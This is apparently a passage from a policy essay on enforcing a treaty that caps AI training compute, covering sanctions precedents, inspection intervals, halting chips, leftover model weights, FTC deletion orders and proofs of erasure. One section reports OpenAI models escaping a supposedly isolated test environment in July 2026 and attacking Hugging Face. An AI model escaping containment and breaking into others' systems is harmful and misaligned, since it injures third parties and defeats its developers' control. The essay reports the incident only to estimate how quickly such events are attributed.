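Restoring UN sanctions on Iran took about six years. The IAEA verified breaches of the nuclear agreement from July 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2025). Britain, France and Germany started the procedure that could restore sanctions on 14 January 2020. The parties extended the talks on 23 January, then extended them indefinitely on 4 February, according to a timeline by Iran Watch. The United States tried to trigger the return of sanctions, known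 as snapback, that August, but the other parties argued that it had lost the right when it left the agreement.

The three European countries finally notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025. In the vote on 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continuing sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the notification.

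The automatic step ran on schedule, and nearly all the delay came from the steps that the parties could extend by consent. The three European countries probably acted when they did because the snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025. China, Russia and Iran dispute the outcome, maintaining that the three had no standing to use snapback, partly because the three hadn't completed the earlier steps.

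Sanctions also penalize a state for continuing but don't directly stop it, and in this case Iran responded by moving to suspend an arrangement with the inspectors. If the procedure in a chip agreement ended with sanctions, the chips would still be running.

The 65 days were short enough in 2015, when Iran's breakout time was supposed to be a year. By April 2024 Iran held so much highly enriched uranium that 65 days was too long. *Detecting and Blocking Iran's Nuclear Breakout* (Heinonen, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2024) estimates that one small installation could turn the 60 per cent stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in about 30 days. A fixed response time likewise becomes too long when an owner keeps buying chips.

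### North Korea and the Russian missile

The IAEA's board found North Korea in noncompliance in April 1993, and about 18 months later, in October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with an important part in getting North Korea to that point. The freeze didn't last, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the finding. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) treats the years from 1992 to 2009 as a single case of noncompliance, covering two treaty commitments, three later agreements and several Security Council resolutions.

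Eighteen months was quick for a negotiated freeze, but 100,000 H100s could complete the Grok 4 run three times over in that period.

Russia's banned missile went unchallenged in public for longer. Baker counts five years between the start of its development and the American accusation that Russia had broken the 1987 missile treaty, known as the INF treaty. According to Ryan (2017), in *After the INF Treaty*, American officials had described Russia as in violation since at least 2014. In 2017 Ryan was still asking whether the treaty could be saved, and he thought the United States was itself close to a violation. The treaty ended in August 2019, and Russia kept the missile.

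Those first five years include the time American intelligence needed to notice the missile and be sure of it, and the time the government spent deciding whether to go public, so they aren't all response lag. The public dates don't show how long each step took. The five years after the accusation are easier to interpret, because by then the United States had made its finding and still couldn't stop the programme.

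### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Some response times are also available from recent incidents in the AI industry, though none involved tampering with a chip. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) dates the activity from 9 to 13 July, with the attack on Hugging Face beginning on 11 July.

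Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, without knowing who was behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, says OpenAI asked that day whether Hugging Face had been affected by an incident OpenAI was investigating. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

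The halt took two days, attribution another week, and the full explanation more than five weeks after that. Hugging Face could act before investigating because the attack was on its own systems. A government that finds tampering in a rival's data centre doesn't have that advantage. OpenAI also had its own models' logs and reason to look for the cause, whereas an owner accused of a prohibited run would have reasons to obstruct the investigation. A week is therefore close to a best case for attribution.

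In another case the delay was much longer. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September about an intrusion on 18 June, 84 days earlier. It isn't clear how much of that time OpenAI took to notice the intrusion and how much it took to decide to report it.

### When more frequent inspections stop helping

The table applies the timing inequality to the Grok 4 run with four response lags. As before, the chips run at 35 per cent of full speed and the owner frees them all overnight. Seven days is about how long OpenAI needed for attribution, 30 days is the assumption used so far, 65 days is the length of the Iran procedure without extensions, and 365 days is still less time than it took to reach the North Korean freeze.

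| Response lag | Longest safe interval, 100,000 H100s | Longest safe interval, 500,000 H100s | Stock above which no interval is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 158 days | 26 days | 2.4 million |
| 30 days | 135 days | 3 days | 550,000 |
| 65 days | 100 days | None | 250,000 |
| 365 days | None | None | 45,000 |

With 500,000 chips the run takes 33 days, so a 65-day procedure is too slow to stop it, even if a camera catches the first broken seal. Spending more on inspections won't help until the procedure is shorter. If the response took seven days, inspecting every 26 days would be enough.

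A 65-day response can stop a run on 100,000 chips before it finishes, but inspecting more often than weekly helps little. Weekly inspections would halt the chips by day 72, with at most 44 per cent of the run done, and daily inspections would halt them by day 66, with at most 40 per cent done. Keeping weekly inspections but shortening the response to 30 days would cut the maximum to 22 per cent.

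The owner may also speed up after being caught. Suppose an owner with 500,000 chips secretly uses 100,000 of them for a run, and inspectors notice on day 30, when the run is 18 per cent complete. At that pace, the run would need another 135 days. But once governments ask for an explanation, the owner no longer has a reason to hide and can put all 500,000 chips on the run, which then finishes in another 27 days. A response that took 30 days would come three days too late. If the owner can free the rest of its chips quickly, inspectors have to calculate the safe interval from the whole stock, not from the number of chips they expect the owner to use in secret.

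If a procedure gives the accused time to explain before switching anything off, the run can continue in the meantime. The five days that MIRI's draft treaty allows would be enough for 500,000 chips to do 15 per cent of the run.

### Halting first and investigating afterwards

The quickest remedy is to stop the affected chips before deciding who was responsible and what the penalty should be. If the agreement required the chips to stop as soon as inspectors reported certain kinds of evidence, governments could take three months over those decisions without adding to L.

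Such a rule could work like snapback. The chips would stay off after a reported anomaly unless the parties voted to turn them back on, so the accused state couldn't use a veto to keep them running. The standard of proof could come from nuclear safeguards. Carlson explains that if significant material is missing or undeclared and its purpose is unknown, the state has to show that the purpose is peaceful, and the IAEA doesn't have to prove that the state is building a bomb. Similarly, unexplained tampering with chips could be enough to keep them off, and inspectors wouldn't have to show what the chips had computed.

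False alarms would interrupt lawful work. If one stopped a site for five days each year, the site would lose 1.4 per cent of its annual computing. That is within the 1 to 2 per cent extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would normally accept for their enclosure, though a pause at a bad moment could cost a company much more than the lost computing. A rival might also raise false alarms on purpose. An agreement could limit how many pauses each state may demand, as MIRI's draft limits challenge inspections.

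Pausing only the suspect chips would be less disruptive, but it wouldn't stop an owner from moving the run to other chips. A network cut-off is a compromise, because it would stall a large training run but let the chips keep answering users' requests. Governments might accept a cut-off on weaker evidence than they would need for a blackout, because a mistaken one would do less harm.

Cutting the power is cruder than stopping a chip through its own safeguards, but it works on any chip, including one whose safeguards the owner has defeated. Both methods depend on who controls the shutoff. A grid operator can't black out a site that generates its own electricity, and inspectors can't keep a cable unplugged after guards have removed them from the building. The shutoff also has to last, because the owner can resume the run from its last checkpoint.

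Chips with expiring licences are designed to stop when their licences run out. If licences last seven days and the issuer renews none while an anomaly is unresolved, the lag would be at most a week plus the time the report takes to reach the issuer. Refusing renewals would stop the owner's untouched chips, which would prevent the sprint described above unless the owner has a class break. The tampered chips may ignore an expired licence, so governments would need a way to cut off their power or network access.

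All of these responses are still proposals. No agreement limiting training runs is in force, so there is no breach for a procedure to deal with. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026 would be an obvious place to negotiate one, but it is unclear whether it will cover compliance, let alone set deadlines for it.

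## What is left after the run is stopped

After the chips are halted, the owner still has the last checkpoint. For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, the checkpoint is a two-terabyte file. It would fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it elsewhere in under half an hour.

Shavit concedes that the weights from a forbidden run may "be copied undetectably", and his scheme does not address that problem. He wants to prevent the model from being trained, because policing its use afterwards would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which he considers unacceptable.

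Model weights are harder to take back than nuclear material because they can be copied. Each kilogram of uranium that Iran shipped abroad under the 2015 agreement was one it no longer had, and inspectors could weigh the rest. An owner who hands over a copy of the weights loses nothing if another copy exists, and inspectors have no known number of copies to check against.

### What half a run is worth

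A model's ability rises roughly with the logarithm of its training compute, so each doubling of compute adds about the same amount. The second half of a run is only one doubling. The Grok 4 run is about nine doublings above the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so an owner stopped halfway through a run of that size would already have done about eight of them.

Models trained with more compute tend to do better on tests of ability as well as on next-word prediction, though the relationship is loose. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds it on two benchmarks. On both, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The data leave out many of the best models because their training compute isn't public.

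Because newer methods get more out of the same compute, a partial run can be compared with a full one from an earlier date. Suppose efficiency improves r-fold each year and the chips stop when a share x of the run is done. The result equals what the full budget would have bought this many months earlier:

12 × ln(1 ÷ x) ÷ ln(r)

Half a run is 7.6 months behind a full run if efficiency triples each year, 4.6 months behind if it improves sixfold, and a year behind if it only doubles.

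The table applies the formula to 100,000 H100s that the owner frees overnight for the Grok 4 run.

| Inspections and response | Share done when the chips stop | Months behind a full run, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days, 30-day response | 73 per cent | 3.5 | 2 |
| Weekly, 65-day response | 44 per cent | 9 | 6 |
| Weekly, 30-day response | 22 per cent | 16 | 10 |
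| Daily, 7-day response | 5 per cent | 33 | 20 |

Quarterly inspections stop this run before it finishes, but they leave the owner with a model only 2 to 3.5 months behind the one it was trying to train.

These figures somewhat overstate what the owner is left with. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, and some of the improvement comes only then. A model sized for the full compute budget is also too large to train well on half of it. An owner who expects an interruption can plan for both problems, for instance by training a smaller model.

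The owner can also keep improving a halted model, often with far fewer chips than the main run needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the main training, such as better fine-tuning, add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. If such improvements worked on a half-trained model, they would make up for the missing half of the run in under eight months.

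### Choosing how much to tolerate

Instead of counting any halt before the end as a success, governments could decide how far behind a cheat must be left, and work back to the inspection interval. If x is the largest share of the run they will tolerate, the longest safe interval becomes:

I < V + x × H ÷ (N × a × u) − L

Suppose the halted model must be no better than one trained on the full compute budget a year earlier. If training efficiency triples each year, the chips have to stop by the time a third of the run is done, which is day 55 for 100,000 H100s. With a 30-day response and no tampering time, inspectors would have to come every 25 days instead of every 135. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the chips have to stop by day 28, and no inspection interval is short enough because the response alone takes 30 days.

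Shavit remarks that overshoots of less than twice the limit matter little. By the same arithmetic, if efficiency triples each year, a run 10 per cent over the limit puts its developer about one month ahead of a lawful developer with the same methods, which supports him. But a run at twice the limit gives a lead of 7.6 months.

An owner who doubled the limit would have a 7.6-month lead, which is unusually long by the standard of competition between reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into a single measure of ability, OpenAI's o1 held the record among reasoning models for 104 days until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it, and OpenAI's o3 overtook Gemini 16 days later. Even a small overshoot could occasionally bring an important new ability, because scaling laws predict particular abilities poorly.

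### Finishing the run elsewhere

An owner who kept the checkpoint can resume the run. Besides the weights, a full checkpoint includes the running averages that common training methods use to guide the next adjustment, so it can be several times the size of the weights alone. It would still fit on a handful of drives.

The more of the run the owner finished before the halt, the less time inspectors have if the owner resumes it. The table shows how long the rest of the Grok 4 run would take on the same 100,000 declared chips or on 10,000 unmonitored ones.

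| Share done at the halt | Time to finish on the declared chips | Longest safe interval, 30-day response | Time to finish on 10,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 days | 135 days | 4.5 years |
| 22 per cent | 128 days | 98 days | 3.5 years |
| 44 per cent | 93 days | 63 days | 2.6 years |
| 73 per cent | 45 days | 15 days | 1.2 years |

If a quarterly inspection catches this owner and governments then let the chips back on under the same schedule, the owner could finish the run six weeks before the next inspection. After a violation, governments have to inspect more often or lower the cap on the owner's chips. They should probably assume that a checkpoint exists even if the owner denies it.

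Inspectors have some chance of catching a resumed run on declared chips. Shavit proposes that every run start from random weights produced by a known generator and a short seed, so that inspectors can confirm that it began from scratch. He meant this to catch owners who report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, but it would also expose a run that started from a forbidden checkpoint. Lawful developers often continue training finished models, so the rule would need an exception for starting weights that inspectors have already approved.

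The rule has no effect on hidden chips. Shavit says that unmonitored chips limit how small a run inspectors can be sure of detecting. An owner with a checkpoint from the stopped run may be able to finish it on hidden chips, even if the run was too large to do on them from scratch. The owner could also give the checkpoint to an ally that has spare chips.

The earlier a run stops, the weaker the model it leaves and the sooner its checkpoint is no longer worth resuming as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, then after 14 months a new run could reach the original target with no more compute than it would take to finish the run stopped at 73 per cent. For the run stopped at 22 per cent, that point comes in less than three months.

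### Orders to delete a model

The closest legal precedent for taking a model away comes from American privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models they built with data they shouldn't have had. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. The paper explains that deleting the data alone may not be enough, because a model remains usable without the data it was built with.

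In 2021 the FTC finalised a settlement that required Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos. Similar orders followed against the owner of a weight-loss app for children in 2022, and against the education platform Edmodo and the camera maker Ring in 2023, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025). The FTC announced three more in 2024.

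These cases give little evidence that deletion would work against a determined cheat. All the orders came from settlements or involved companies that had closed. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute specifically provided for it. Everalbum had shut down its app before the order. Its successor, Paravision, kept operating and said that its current model used no data from the app, according to the law firm Weil (2021).

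A model can also spread beyond the company that receives the order. In December 2023 the FTC told the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition data and any models derived from it, and to instruct others who had received the data to do the same. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* points out that those others weren't parties to the settlement, so it is unclear what would happen if they refused.

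The most recent case relied on the company's own statements. In April 2026 the AI company Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid that it had received in 2014, along with the facial recognition models it had trained on them, according to CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data and told a congresswoman's office that the models were gone, but it didn't answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them.

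The FTC's settlement with OkCupid did not require any deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that, on the day the agency released the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said people viewed such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he left the option open.

Deletion orders can still be useful against a company. If the company sold access to a forbidden model, customers and employees could report it, so an order would remove most of the commercial reason to keep a copy. An order would have less effect on a state that wanted the model for its own laboratories or armed forces, because the state wouldn't need customers.

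An order would also have to define what the owner must delete. The FTC's wording covers anything that originated "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend objects that a tiny share of bad data could then force the deletion of a valuable model, and would have courts consider the company's culpability, the hardship on each side and the alternatives. Deliberate tampering with a safeguard would weigh heavily in favour of deletion. But an owner who had trained lawfully up to the limit and then continued would have a reasonable claim to keep the checkpoint saved when training reached the limit.

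Scher and Thiergart consider a milder measure, in which the owner trains a model to lose its dangerous knowledge and inspectors check this partly by repeating some of the chips' work. They consider current techniques insufficient and estimate that the measure needs one to five more years of development. It might help with a model that the owner is allowed to keep, but a hidden copy of the original would still have the dangerous knowledge.

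### Proving that a copy is gone

Computer scientists have methods for proving that a device has erased its memory. Typically, the inspector makes the device fill its memory with fresh data, which leaves no room for the old contents, and then asks questions that the device can answer in time only if it has stored the new data.

Another device can help the tested device with its answers, so most earlier software methods required inspectors to isolate the tested device during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three methods and proves them secure if communication with any outside helper is relatively slow. These methods would make it easier to test a storage system in a working data centre, though somebody would have to adapt them to storage of that size.

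Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the device the inspectors test. If the owner copied the weights the night before, the inspectors would see a clean drive and the owner would still have the model. To prove that no copy exists, the inspectors would have to know that none had left the building since the run began.

That requires controls in place before the tampering starts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device for the connections between a cluster and the outside world. Like the design in Cankaya's system overview, it relies on taps that record hashes for a later audit. The device would also remove hidden signals that the audit can't catch, such as messages encoded in traffic timing or packet headers.

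The design is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work through the tapped cables. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, because it splits the light in the optical fibres passively and uses a joint coin-flip procedure where it needs random numbers. The estimated cost of a demonstration device is about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts.

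Someone could still carry a drive out, so the site would need guards and searches as well as taps. With these in place, inspectors who found tampering could keep the site sealed, supervise the erasure of its storage and have some reason to believe that the model was gone. This wouldn't work if the state had expelled the inspectors, because it could then copy whatever it liked.

Another precaution is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips in the building can use them. This protects a lawful model against thieves, but it is less convincing against an owner who has already defeated the safeguards on those chips and may be able to extract the keys.

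### Chips to run the model

Weights are useless without chips to run them, so governments could also try to deny the owner those chips. This works best against large-scale use. In the audit Cankaya worked through in the earlier system overview, each chip answered about 85,000 requests a day with a model of 13 billion weights. If the computation per request rises in proportion to the number of weights, the same chip could answer about 1,100 a day with a trillion-weight model. Ten million requests a day would then take around 9,000 chips. An owner using the model throughout an economy or an army would need many times more, and could hardly hide them.

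A small group needs far fewer chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each fit in the memory of 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Developers often compress finished models to one byte per weight with little loss of quality, which lets them fit on 13. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unregistered, so an unregistered cluster could run a frontier model even though it is too small to train one in any reasonable time. Shavit adds that people can run models on consumer graphics cards.

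### How fast the weights age

Some argue that leftover weights matter little because leading models are soon overtaken. Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. At that rate, a frontier model hidden by its owner would be 14 points behind a year later, more than the gap of about 10 points between o1-mini and o3.

Newer models can also overtake larger ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 outperformed the older model on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

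That is a good argument under an agreement that lets frontier models keep improving. If a company were caught with a half-finished model, its competitors would pass it within months, even if it kept every copy. But the model would still have all its abilities after falling behind.

It also fails if the agreement is meant to stop frontier AI from advancing. If an owner with 100,000 H100s began a training run the size of Grok 4's under MIRI's draft, and inspectors stopped it on day 8 with 5 per cent done, the owner would have used 24 times the legal limit on training compute. If algorithms improved by 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes, developers who kept to the limit would need almost eight years to match the result.
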